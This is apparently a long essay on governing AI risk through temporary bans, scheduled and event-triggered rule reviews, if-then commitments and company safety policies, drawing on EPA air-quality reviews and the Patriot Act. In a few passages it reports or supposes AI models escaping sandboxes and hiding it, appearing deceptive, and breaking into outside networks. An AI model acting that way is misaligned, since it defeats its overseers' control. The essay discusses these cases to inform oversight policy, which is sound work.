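The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is incoherent. Such a principle forbids any step that might do serious harm until somebody proves it safe. But restrictions can also do serious harm. Keeping a drug off the market can kill patients it would have saved, and blocking nuclear power can lead a country to burn more coal. The principle therefore forbids the activity, the restriction and doing nothing. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than the dangers of going without it.

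This is correct, and Bostrom's count of the deaths during a delay is an extreme example of a harm that precaution can cause. But a limited restriction doesn't need the strong principle. A government that bans one activity for one year only has to believe that the value of keeping the choice open is greater than the loss from a year's delay. The Commission's version is not strong in Sunstein's sense either, since officials have to weigh the costs of acting and must not aim at zero risk. Sunstein accepts some precaution against catastrophic or irreversible harm, as long as people count the costs on both sides.

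The reply works only while the restriction really is limited. By its fourth year, the European halt needed a much better justification than in its first, because the losses it caused had grown and the easiest lessons had been learned. The test should therefore be applied again at each renewal.

An expiry date is also a poor answer for anyone who believes the activity could cause human extinction. In their view, the ban will lapse on an arbitrary day while the danger remains. They can argue for renewal but may lose the vote. Provisional precaution guarantees them only time to persuade others, which is probably the most that people who disagree this deeply could accept.

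### Conditions that AI lacks

The 1974 moratorium succeeded in unusually favourable circumstances. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders often knew each other, and most depended on public grants that the government could withdraw. The organisers could also list the experiments that worried them. Commercial stakes were low, since Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, opened only in 1976.

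AI partly meets the first condition. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, so a regulator would know which companies to contact. But these companies rely on private money, compete for customers, and already sell the products that a restriction might hold back. Other developers are close behind them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect emergency restrictions to gain only a few months.

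The scope of a restriction is also harder to define for AI than for biology. A biologist usually knows before an experiment which genes will go into which organism. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and the skill that helps a model repair software can also help it attack a network. A rule forbidding "dangerous AI research" would be nearly impossible to apply. A rule triggered when a model passes a particular test would be clearer, but it would give developers a reason to avoid running the test or to make the model fail it.

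AI also lacks agreed conditions for ending a temporary restriction. The scientists at Asilomar could match each kind of experiment to a level of containment. Developers have no comparable scale for deciding which safeguards would make a given model safe enough to publish, and experts who disagree about whether AI is a controllable tool will probably disagree about any proposed scale. A ban that lasts "until AI is safe" would therefore probably follow the same course as the European halt.

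What happens abroad also matters more for AI than it did for GM crops. While Europe hesitated, farmers elsewhere planted GM crops, which covered 102 million hectares worldwide by 2006, according to Oliva and Zarrilli. Europeans could still decide what to grow at home, but people in Europe can download an AI model the same day someone publishes it in another country.

These difficulties are most serious for a broad restriction, such as the general pause on AI development that some people have called for. The hypothetical rule at the start of this section avoids several of them. It restricts only publication, which is easy to observe, and lets the developer earn money from the model. It would still fail if a foreign developer published an equally capable model during the year, and a legislature would have to give officials the power to impose it before the first such model appeared.

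Twelve months would be enough for some deliberation. If recruiting members and preparing evidence took four and a half months, as in Ireland, an average citizens' jury could finish before the end of the sixth month. The legislature would have the remaining six months to consider the jury's advice and the institute's test results before voting on whether to renew the ban.

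## Rules reviewed on a schedule or when something happens

The hypothetical 12-month ban on publishing a model ended with a vote on whether to renew it. Legislators can also schedule a review of a permanent rule, which lets them adopt an imperfect version sooner. *Adaptive review* means designing a rule so that people monitor it and revise it at set times or when specified events occur. This saves time only if the reviews happen before the rule is out of date and can lead to changes in it.

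### Planned adaptive regulation

In IRGC's version, planned adaptive regulation, officials also fund research on the questions the next review will have to answer. IRGC's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015) reserves the term for policies with an early commitment both to re-evaluate and to gather new information. A law doesn't qualify just because legislators can amend it, since they can amend almost any law.

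Rules without such a plan can stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University gave an example in IRGC's 2016 conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*. When engineers did not fully understand metal casting, regulators required manufacturers to add extra metal to cast parts. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement is still in place.

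The research done for a review matters as much as the review's date. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) point out in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that hardly anyone has a reason to study a decision further once everyone treats it as permanent. An upcoming review gives researchers and their funders a reason to find out whether the original assumptions were right.

### One cycle of American air quality review

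The best-developed example is the American system of air quality standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air, and since 1980 the Clean Air Act has required it to review each limit every five years. EPA's *Process of Reviewing the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* describes the steps:

1. EPA asks the public for new evidence and publishes a plan with a schedule and the main questions.
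2. Its scientists assess the research on what the pollutant does to people and the environment.
3. Where useful, staff estimate the harm that would remain under the present limit and under alternatives.
4. Staff set out the options that the science could support.
5. The head of the agency, the Administrator, proposes a decision, hears public comments and makes it final.

An independent committee of experts reviews the drafts from steps 2 to 4, and the public can comment on them.

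These reviews have changed what the agency regulates as well as how strictly. EPA first limited all airborne particles together. Later research linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, so EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across in 1987 and added a limit for those under 2.5 in 1997. McCray and colleagues doubt that this would have happened as readily without compulsory reviews. Congress also gave EPA more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and set up a ten-year programme aimed at the coming reviews. Morgan, however, considered research the weaker part of many adaptive systems, including this one.

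The most recent decisions show how much a review depends on judgment. According to the federal appeals court ruling *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the expert committee could not agree in 2020 on whether the yearly limit of 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre was strict enough. Some members stressed the uncertainty in the evidence, while others stressed studies that found harm below the limit. The EPA Administrator kept the limit. After a change of president, EPA reopened the question in 2021 and added recent studies to its assessment. The committee then agreed unanimously that the limit should fall, but not on how far, and in March 2024 a new Administrator chose 9. New science and new politics both played a part, and nobody can cleanly separate them. The law requires "an adequate margin of safety", and no study can determine how much is adequate.

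### How often EPA met the deadline

The law required nine reviews of the particle limits by the end of 2020. EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* shows five decisions, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2013 and 2020. The gaps between them ranged from a little over six years to ten. The 2024 decision came within five years of the 2020 one, but it was an optional early revision.

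Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey from April, found that the reviews for the other five pollutants are all overdue too. EPA last reviewed its carbon monoxide limits in 2011. Environmental groups often sued to force late reviews in the past, but none has done so for these five under the current Trump administration, because they expect to dislike the result. A legal deadline evidently has little effect unless someone wants the review and can sue to get it.

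The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* checked more than 1,000 deadlines across the main Clean Air Act programmes for factories, power plants and other fixed sources. EPA missed 84 percent of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute is a think tank that campaigns against much environmental regulation, and its figure covers many duties besides these reviews, but the particle reviews have also run late. Some members of Congress want to relax the deadline. *H.R. 4218* (2025) would extend the interval to ten years, and a House committee approved it by 27 votes to 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Carter's CLEAR Act advances to full House for action*. McCray and colleagues also thought that more than five years might be adequate, given the pace of the science. That much delay is tolerable for air pollution research but probably too long for AI research.

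A revised rule also takes time to put into effect. EPA had two years to identify the areas that break the 2024 limit, and it missed that deadline. In July 2026 a court ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The new deadline is more than five and a half years after EPA announced the early revision. Once the areas are identified, state and local governments will still have to write plans for cleaning up the air.

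### Why planned adaptation is rare

McCray and colleagues looked for other American programmes that routinely update old rules. They asked lawyers and agency staff for suggestions and collected 32 federal initiatives, mostly concerned with health, safety and the environment. They dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that the reviews had happened or had changed anything important. Six of the dropped initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years.

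Of the rest, some agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence, and others had gathered evidence but not acted on it. The highway safety agency, for instance, published studies of how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had adjusted a rule because of them. Only five programmes both gathered new evidence and acted on it: those for air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal feed.

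Five out of 32 isn't the share of all American rules that adapt. The researchers were looking for promising cases, so the true share is surely lower. Their explanations for the scarcity are partly conjecture, but they are plausible:

- **Regulators** find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon change, worry about seeming to give in to pressure, and lack money to re-examine old decisions.
- **Companies** may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that upsets their plans.
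- **Campaign groups** may fear that richer opponents will outlast them if they have to fight the same battle every few years.

In the programmes that did adapt, somebody outside the agency had usually insisted on it.

IRGC takes the companies' complaint seriously but replies that some instability is unavoidable when the technology is changing. A company can prepare for a review on a known date more easily than for a sudden overhaul after a disaster. This is a good answer to worries about timing, but a weaker one to worries about content, because a company that knows the date of a review still knows little about its outcome. AI developers have a weak case against yearly reviews, since their own products change several times a year. A company building a data centre to last for decades has a better one.

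The campaign groups' worry is harder to answer. Each review needs people who can read long technical documents and attend meetings, and a company with permanent staff for this will be at every meeting. Over several reviews, a rule can drift towards the interests of whoever keeps attending. As a partial safeguard, all five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. This makes it harder to bias the evidence, but lobbyists can still try to influence the people who decide.

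### Calendar dates and trigger events

Aircraft safety has no fixed review cycle. The planning consists of having investigators ready before a crash happens. When a civil aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends them to find the cause, but it has no power to change the rules itself. In 1974, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft had failed in flight, critics accused the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's proposed remedies, and Congress made the board independent the following year. McCray and colleagues report that the board has since issued more than 10,000 safety recommendations for all kinds of transport, and that the authorities have carried out over 80 percent of them.

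Scheduled reviews are better suited to evidence that builds up slowly, as with air pollution, where no single day's deaths would prompt a review. They also force people to re-examine a rule that everyone would rather leave alone. But officials can change the timing to suit themselves. In 2012 the United States set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025, with a review part-way through. The Obama administration finished its part of the review in January 2017, more than a year early and a week before leaving office, and kept the targets. The Trump administration then reopened the review and loosened them.

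Event-driven reviews can start sooner, and they give the public an obvious reason for changing the rules. Kenneth Oye of MIT told the IRGC conference that regulators often need a clear trigger before people will accept a reform. But somebody has to notice the event and report it. The US Food and Drug Administration long relied on doctors to report side effects after a drug went on sale. Doctors were busy, and they first had to suspect a drug they had chosen themselves. AI companies would face a similar conflict if they had to report that their own model had done something dangerous.

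Waiting for a crash is also unacceptable if the first one could be a global catastrophe. The NTSB also studies near misses, and AI regulators could study dangerous test results in the same way. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* suggests combining scheduled reviews with event triggers in government offices that use AI. Officials would review their controls every three or six months, and certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would bring in stricter controls immediately. The proposal is untested, but the combination is sensible because scheduled reviews can catch events that nobody thought to list as triggers.

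A review triggered by an event can be quick only if it can also be narrow. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's 2024 limit on fine particles and rejected the argument that every early revision needs a "thorough review" of all the science. Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that the ruling lets EPA respond faster to new findings. The ruling also makes it easier to loosen limits. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) noted that the current EPA, which had wanted to reconsider the 2024 limit, can now do so without the full review. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling.

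### The longest tolerable interval

The formula for the decision window can also show how often a rule needs revising. Let *k* now be the largest growth in capability that a rule can bear before it stops doing its job, and *d* the doubling time in months. The longest tolerable interval, *R*, is then

R = d × log₂ k

Suppose a government office lets AI agents work unattended as long as an employee checks their output at the end of each day. When officials write the rule, the agents can handle tasks that would take a person two hours. The officials think the daily check will become useless once the agents can handle 16-hour tasks, because the agents will do too much in a day for anyone to follow. So *k* is 8, which is three doublings. With METR's recent doubling time of about four months, *R* is 4 × 3, or 12 months. With the 6.5 months from METR's whole record, it is 19.5 months.

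*R* has to include the time a review takes, because it runs from the date of the evidence behind the old rule to the date the new rule takes effect. If each review takes *D* months, reviews must therefore start no more than *R* − *D* months apart. With an *R* of 12 months and a five-month review, the office has to start one at least every seven months. If the rule could withstand only one doubling, *R* would be four months, and a five-month review would always finish too late. The officials would then need a faster review or a rule that can withstand more change.

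EPA's early revision of the particle limit took 33 months from announcement to final rule. A capability that doubles every four months would grow about 300-fold in that time.

As with the decision window, an error in *k* has only a modest effect, but an error in *d* has a large one. If the time horizon began to double every two months, the office would have six months instead of twelve, which is barely longer than its review. Officials can avoid guessing by tying reviews to the measurement, for example by starting one whenever the time horizon has doubled twice since the last. Reviews would then happen more or less often as the technology sped up or slowed down. However, this needs a measurement that keeps working, and by May 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models.

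How long a rule stays useful as AI changes depends heavily on how it is written. Almost any change makes a list of approved models outdated, but a duty to report serious incidents can last for years because it doesn't depend on what the models can do.

### Review in AI law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to check once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It can amend the high-risk list without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months, but adding a banned practice takes a new law. The Commission can also change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the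 public sector* observes that a good deal of recent progress came from improvements made after a model's initial training. A threshold for training alone can miss these improvements, so the power to change it is useful.

The first major change to the Act, the 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules, came through an ordinary amending law, not through any of these scheduled reviews. The postponement was adaptation of a sort, but it mostly gave companies more time and gave regulators no new information about whether the rules would work.

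California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If a company makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Starting in 2027, a state department must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, such as which models it covers, though only the legislature can make those updates.

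The table shows how much a capability would grow between reviews at these intervals, ignoring the time each review takes.

| Interval | Example | Growth if *d* = 4 months | Growth if *d* = 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Proposed quarterly review of AI in government offices | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | Company policies under SB 53; lists in the EU AI Act | 8 times | 3.6 times |
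| 4 years | Full evaluation of the EU AI Act | 4,096 times | 167 times |
| 5 years | American air quality standards | 32,768 times | About 600 times |

The yearly reviews are defensible for rules that can tolerate an eightfold change. The four-year evaluation is too slow to protect people from a new capability, so the Act depends on the Commission to use its other powers between evaluations.

The International AI Safety Report first came out in January 2025, and its second edition followed in February 2026. The field moved too fast for a yearly report, so two shorter updates came out in between, in October and November 2025. The updates give governments more recent evidence, but no government has to reconsider a rule when a new edition appears. The report could easily become another case where governments learn something and don't change their rules.

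### When companies revise their own policies

AI companies revise their safety policies more often than legislatures revise laws, and the changes can make the policies stricter or looser. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its policy tracks and said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for.

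Anthropic has loosened its policy too. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied a stricter security level to a model, it removed the requirement that this level withstand sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training if it lacked the required safeguards, and promised regular public reports on risk instead. The company argued that pausing while others continued would not make the world safer.

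Loosening a rule can be reasonable. EPA's reviews have relaxed some standards, and Amodei's complaint that some requirements used up effort without reducing risk is a fair reason to drop them. Whether loosening is justified depends on whether the company has learned that the danger is smaller than it thought or that the safeguard is useless. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's argument about stopping alone rest on competition instead, and even if they are right about the competition, that doesn't make the public safer.

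The companies also lack the separation of roles found in all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified. The same company tests the model, interprets the results, decides whether to change the policy and profits from the release. SB 53 requires the company to explain an important change to the policy, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

### Expiry dates that people renew by habit

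An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, is the strongest kind of scheduled review, because the rule ends unless legislators act. Morgan recommends sunset clauses to force reconsideration, but they can fail to do so, as they did with the USA PATRIOT Act.

Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set a new expiry date for the other two and then extended them repeatedly, including three times in 2010 and 2011. One of these was section 215, which let investigators demand business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next year, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat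 to the United States in which this collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

When section 215 came up for renewal before 2015, most of the public and many members of Congress did not know how the government was using it. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote but did not give members the evidence they needed. Once people knew, the next expiry date did lead to changes. Congress let section 215 lapse briefly in June 2015, then restored it without bulk collection, and in 2020 let the expanded power expire.

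Legislators could also keep renewing an emergency restriction on AI because nobody wants the blame if something goes wrong after it lapses. The same could happen with an emergency permission for a government to use AI in surveillance or defence. Independent evidence before each vote would help, as would requiring officials to disclose how they have used the power. Secrecy about weapons or intelligence work would make both difficult.

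### Room for the public

Members of the public can comment at several stages of an EPA review, but the documents are long and technical, and Oye noted that the public has limited capacity to improve regulations and limited interest in doing so. If reviews came every few months, volunteers couldn't keep up, and the work would fall to officials, academics and company staff. That is tolerable if the question is whether a test still detects a dangerous capability. But if the question is how much danger to accept, frequent review could leave an ambiguous risk to specialists without anyone having decided to do so.

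Adaptive review may also fail to calm a dispute about values. David Reiner of the University of Cambridge told the IRGC conference that opponents of shale gas in Europe rejected even pilot projects because they expected a small permission to lead to a large one. Someone who thinks a technology is wrong has little reason to accept it on trial, even with a review scheduled.

One way to keep a role for the public is to review value questions and technical questions on different schedules. A citizens' jury could decide which harms a model must not make possible and how large a margin of safety people want. Specialists would then update the tests every few months within those limits. The public would revisit its decisions every few years, or sooner if the specialists wanted to exceed the limits or a new capability changed what was at stake. A jury takes about six months, including recruitment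 and preparation, so it could fit into a yearly review when necessary.

Somebody still has to judge when a technical change has become a change in values, and specialists may not notice or may prefer not to say. A simple safeguard would be to let officials tighten a limit on their own but send any proposal to loosen one back to the jury. Oye found that companies already fear that regulation will only get stricter, and this safeguard would give them more reason to. Officials could ease that fear by letting each emergency tightening expire unless the jury confirms it.

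## Deliberating before a capability arrives

*Anticipatory deliberation* means discussing a capability, and how to respond to it, before the capability exists. For example, a citizens' jury can set limits for AI models before any model is close to reaching them. In the timing condition, anticipatory deliberation shortens *s*, the delay before deliberation starts.

Suppose a dangerous capability will appear in 24 months and spread too widely to be recalled 6 months later, so *W* is 30 months. If people wait until they see the capability, *s* is 24 months and they have 6 months to reach a decision and enforce it. If they start preparing today and take as long as Ireland took over abortion, *s* is 4.5 months and *D* is 25 months, so the decision takes effect with about two weeks to spare.

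An early start also lets people divide *D* into two parts. They can do the slow work of discussing and legislating beforehand. Once the capability appears, officials only have to confirm that it is real and carry out the agreed response.

### Anticipatory governance

Social scientists tried this approach on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. A 2003 American law called for regular public input into decisions about nanotechnology research, and the National Science Foundation then funded a centre at Arizona State University to study the field's effects on society. Guston (2010) describes the centre's work in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* and defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

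Anticipatory governance has three parts. *Foresight* means working out several plausible futures for people to discuss, which Guston insists is different from predicting which one will happen. *Engagement* brings members of the public together with researchers, so that each side learns what the other knows and wants. *Integration* places social scientists alongside scientists and engineers, where they can influence the research. Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, argue that the three have to go together. People need possible futures to discuss, and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what the public cares about.

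Guston reports that one workshop explored the future of a table-top device for detecting disease in blood or saliva before symptoms appear, and that the researchers building the device changed the focus of their work afterwards. In spring 2008 the centre held a citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement at six places across the United States. Guston considers the forum proof that ordinary people can judge a technology sensibly while it is still emerging, though he acknowledges concerns about the online part and the demands on participants. These results show that people can hold the discussion early, but none shows that a government later made a better decision. Guston is also assessing his own centre's work.

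### If-then commitments

The best-known way to turn early discussion about AI into a decision is the *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated action if a stated capability or event appears. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The "if" is met when, with the model's help, the novice would have a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

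The "then" part requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such help, and to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when a model gets close to having the capability.

Testers can't ask volunteers to build the weapon, which would be the most direct test, so they use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from the danger level, but passing them doesn't show that it is close. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a buffer by starting the safeguards when a model seems to be approaching that level.

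He thinks such a commitment could appeal to people who expect the capability soon, because they would expect to get important safeguards quickly. He thinks it could also appeal to people who expect the capability much later or never, because they would expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

### An agreement between people who disagree

Suppose Ana thinks the next generation of AI agents has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and Ben thinks the chance is 30 percent. Both think a six-month halt for an outside investigation would be worthwhile if the chance were above 5 percent, so only Ben wants a halt today.

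They then agree on a warning sign. In an independent test, an agent breaks out of a sealed computer environment and hides that it has done so. Both believe that 90 percent of agents that would go on to cause a catastrophe would show this sign, and that 10 percent of harmless ones would. If someone's estimate before the test is *p*, Bayes' rule gives their estimate after seeing the sign:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

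For Ana this is 0.009/0.108, or about 8 percent. The same reasoning gives the estimates after a clean result.

| | Before the test | If the sign appears | If the result is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Ben | 30% | 79% | 4.5% |

If the sign appears, Ana's and Ben's estimates will both be above 5 percent, and both will want the halt. If it doesn't, both estimates will be below 5 percent, and both will be willing to go ahead. They can therefore sign an agreement before the test, even though their estimates will remain far apart whatever the result. Ana thinks the agreement has an 11 percent chance of leading to a halt, and Ben thinks it has a 34 percent chance.

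The agreement depends on the test giving few false alarms and missing few dangerous agents. If Ana thought that half of all harmless agents would also break out and hide it, the sign would raise her estimate only to 1.8 percent, and she would refuse to halt. If the test caught only 60 percent of dangerous agents, a clean result would leave Ben's estimate at 16 percent, and he would refuse to go ahead.

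It also depends on their values. If Ana cared more about the medical advances that a halt would delay, she might accept a risk of up to 10 percent, and then her 8 percent would not be enough. They still disagree about what developers should do before the test, and they haven't decided what would justify ending the halt after six months.

They no longer have to agree on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to settle. They still have to agree on what a particular test result would mean and how much danger is acceptable, and disagreements of this kind make a risk ambiguous. But they can discuss both questions before any company has a finished model to defend.

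### What companies did with their promises

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar policies as of March 2026 (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). But Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

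Anthropic's first important threshold concerned help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, so it applied the stricter safeguards it had promised, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Karnofsky, who now works for Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy.

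The threshold was much less clear than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

The next thresholds would have required much more, which people generally understood to mean protecting models from theft by foreign governments. The company's leaders thought their models might well reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.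 In February 2026, before its models reached these thresholds, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead", according to an executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Some people felt betrayed. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, and that he had written about escape clauses before. Anthropic's policy had one, which according to Williams and Freund originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund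 think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. On balance, they still prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not have kept.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities in its coming model, Astra. OpenAI paused some internal work and delayed the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "critical" threshold. The same day, the company announced that it was rewriting the policy containing that threshold because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building,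 according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

These companies acted on their thresholds when the burden was moderate. Anthropic built filters, and OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and accepted monitoring that uses roughly 20 percent more computing power. But Anthropic gave up the promise that might have delayed it by years. Two companies are too few to prove a rule, but companies seem most likely to break a promise when it is hardest to keep, which may also be when the danger is greatest.

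Informal expectations are even easier to abandon. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers warning signs that people might have written down in 2020, such as an AI model that seems deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and development has continued. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody made those commitments in 2020 and it is easy to choose signs in hindsight. With a written commitment and a precise test, people could at least have told whether the models had met the condition.

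The obvious remedy is to take the decision away from the company that would pay for it. An outside body could run the test, and a law could require the response. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run. A law that covered every developer in a country would also weaken the argument about competitors, although foreign rivals would remain. That argument had lost some force by September 2026, when the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI later proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal did not specify the exact threshold for the first check or how a developer would pass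 it.

### Rehearsed procedures

A promise is also useless if nobody knows how to carry it out quickly. Elaine Scarry of Harvard considers this problem in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). Governments often claim that an emergency leaves no time for ordinary deliberation. In *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*, Scarry calls this claim spurious and says that thinking and emergency action are "deeply compatible".

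One of the book's examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. When someone's heart stops, a bystander has only minutes to act. Doctors worked out the steps over many years, and the bystander learned them in a class, so most of the thinking is already done. Scarry also describes Canadian communities that agree in advance to help one another in a disaster, and Switzerland's shelters for its whole population. Her main concern is nuclear weapons, which a president can launch without asking Congress or the public.

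AI companies and regulators could rehearse in the same way. They would have to settle who confirms a dangerous test result, who may stop a training run, and whom they must tell. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, but that would achieve little if staff then had to argue over who had the authority to act. The monitoring also has to be switched on, and when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI was not running the monitoring on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

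The planned response must also be quick enough to work. The 1976 proposal to stockpile swine flu vaccine was in effect an if-then commitment, and a rehearsal could have tested whether distributing the vaccine later would take too long, as was feared.

Nobody has practical experience of an AI catastrophe to learn from, as doctors have with cardiac arrest, so people have to rehearse with invented scenarios. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as the leaders of governments and technology companies, and decide how to develop AI and how to deal with one another as its capabilities grow.

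Some patterns recurred. Races between players made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Computer security mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

The people who ran the sessions reported these findings, and they had no comparison group. The game's rules also reflect its designers' beliefs about AI, so it can't show how likely a real race is to end badly. It is better evidence about preparation, because a team can discover during a game that nobody can enforce its agreement, before it makes a real one.

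### Speculative dangers and mistaken guesses

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann would object to much of this. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises ethical debates that treat a remote possibility as something that demands attention now. For example, someone says that *if* brain implants could ever read thoughts, *then* society must protect people's mental privacy, and soon people are discussing the law without asking whether such implants are possible. He argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to implausible futures neglect the technologies already changing their lives.

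One of Nordmann's examples is a report from a workshop on communication through brain implants. Patients could transmit 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, so the report suggested that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. They did not, but in 2023 a Stanford team turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, a little under half of normal speed. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but the possibility deserved some attention.

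Nordmann also criticizes Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because nobody could be confident that it would not happen. Nordmann was right that a lack of certainty is a weak reason to take something seriously, because it applies equally to countless other possibilities. But Bostrom's advice has held up better than Nordmann's example, now that AI agents complete many of OpenAI's research tasks without help.

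An if-then commitment avoids Nordmann's main complaint because it stays conditional. Ana doesn't have to believe that a catastrophe is coming, and nobody halts anything until the sign appears. Nordmann's comparison with global warming also provides a useful test, since people there first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. AI's growing ability to attack computer networks passes this test, because the UK's AI Security Institute has measured it. Many other imagined capabilities do not, and a government with money for only one or two citizens' juries should leave those for later. Even then, his point about scarcity applies, because a jury on future dangers may replace one on the harm that chatbots do today.

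Even careful people may prepare for the wrong danger. Anthropic had listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but it removed the references to them when it revised its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think cyber operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. About two months after the revision, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke into the AI Security Institute's first test network.

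Karnofsky replied in 2024 that perfect foresight isn't necessary, because one safeguard can protect against several dangers. His example was stronger security against the theft of models. In 2026 he still thought such security extremely important, but worried that concentrating on it had led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general.

Guston's method is a better answer, because people who discuss several futures depend less on any one of them. They can also agree in advance on how to respond to surprises. For instance, a company could promise to delay a release whenever a model does far better on any safety test than its developers predicted. This would catch some dangers nobody had listed, but only if the tests happened to cover them.

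### Public interest in hypothetical risks

It is hard to draw a large audience to discuss a danger that may never arrive. Guston's centre held monthly discussions at a science museum in Phoenix, and 40 to 50 people usually came. The 2008 forum shows that people will engage with an emerging technology once organisers recruit them, but it does not show that other people will be interested in their conclusions.

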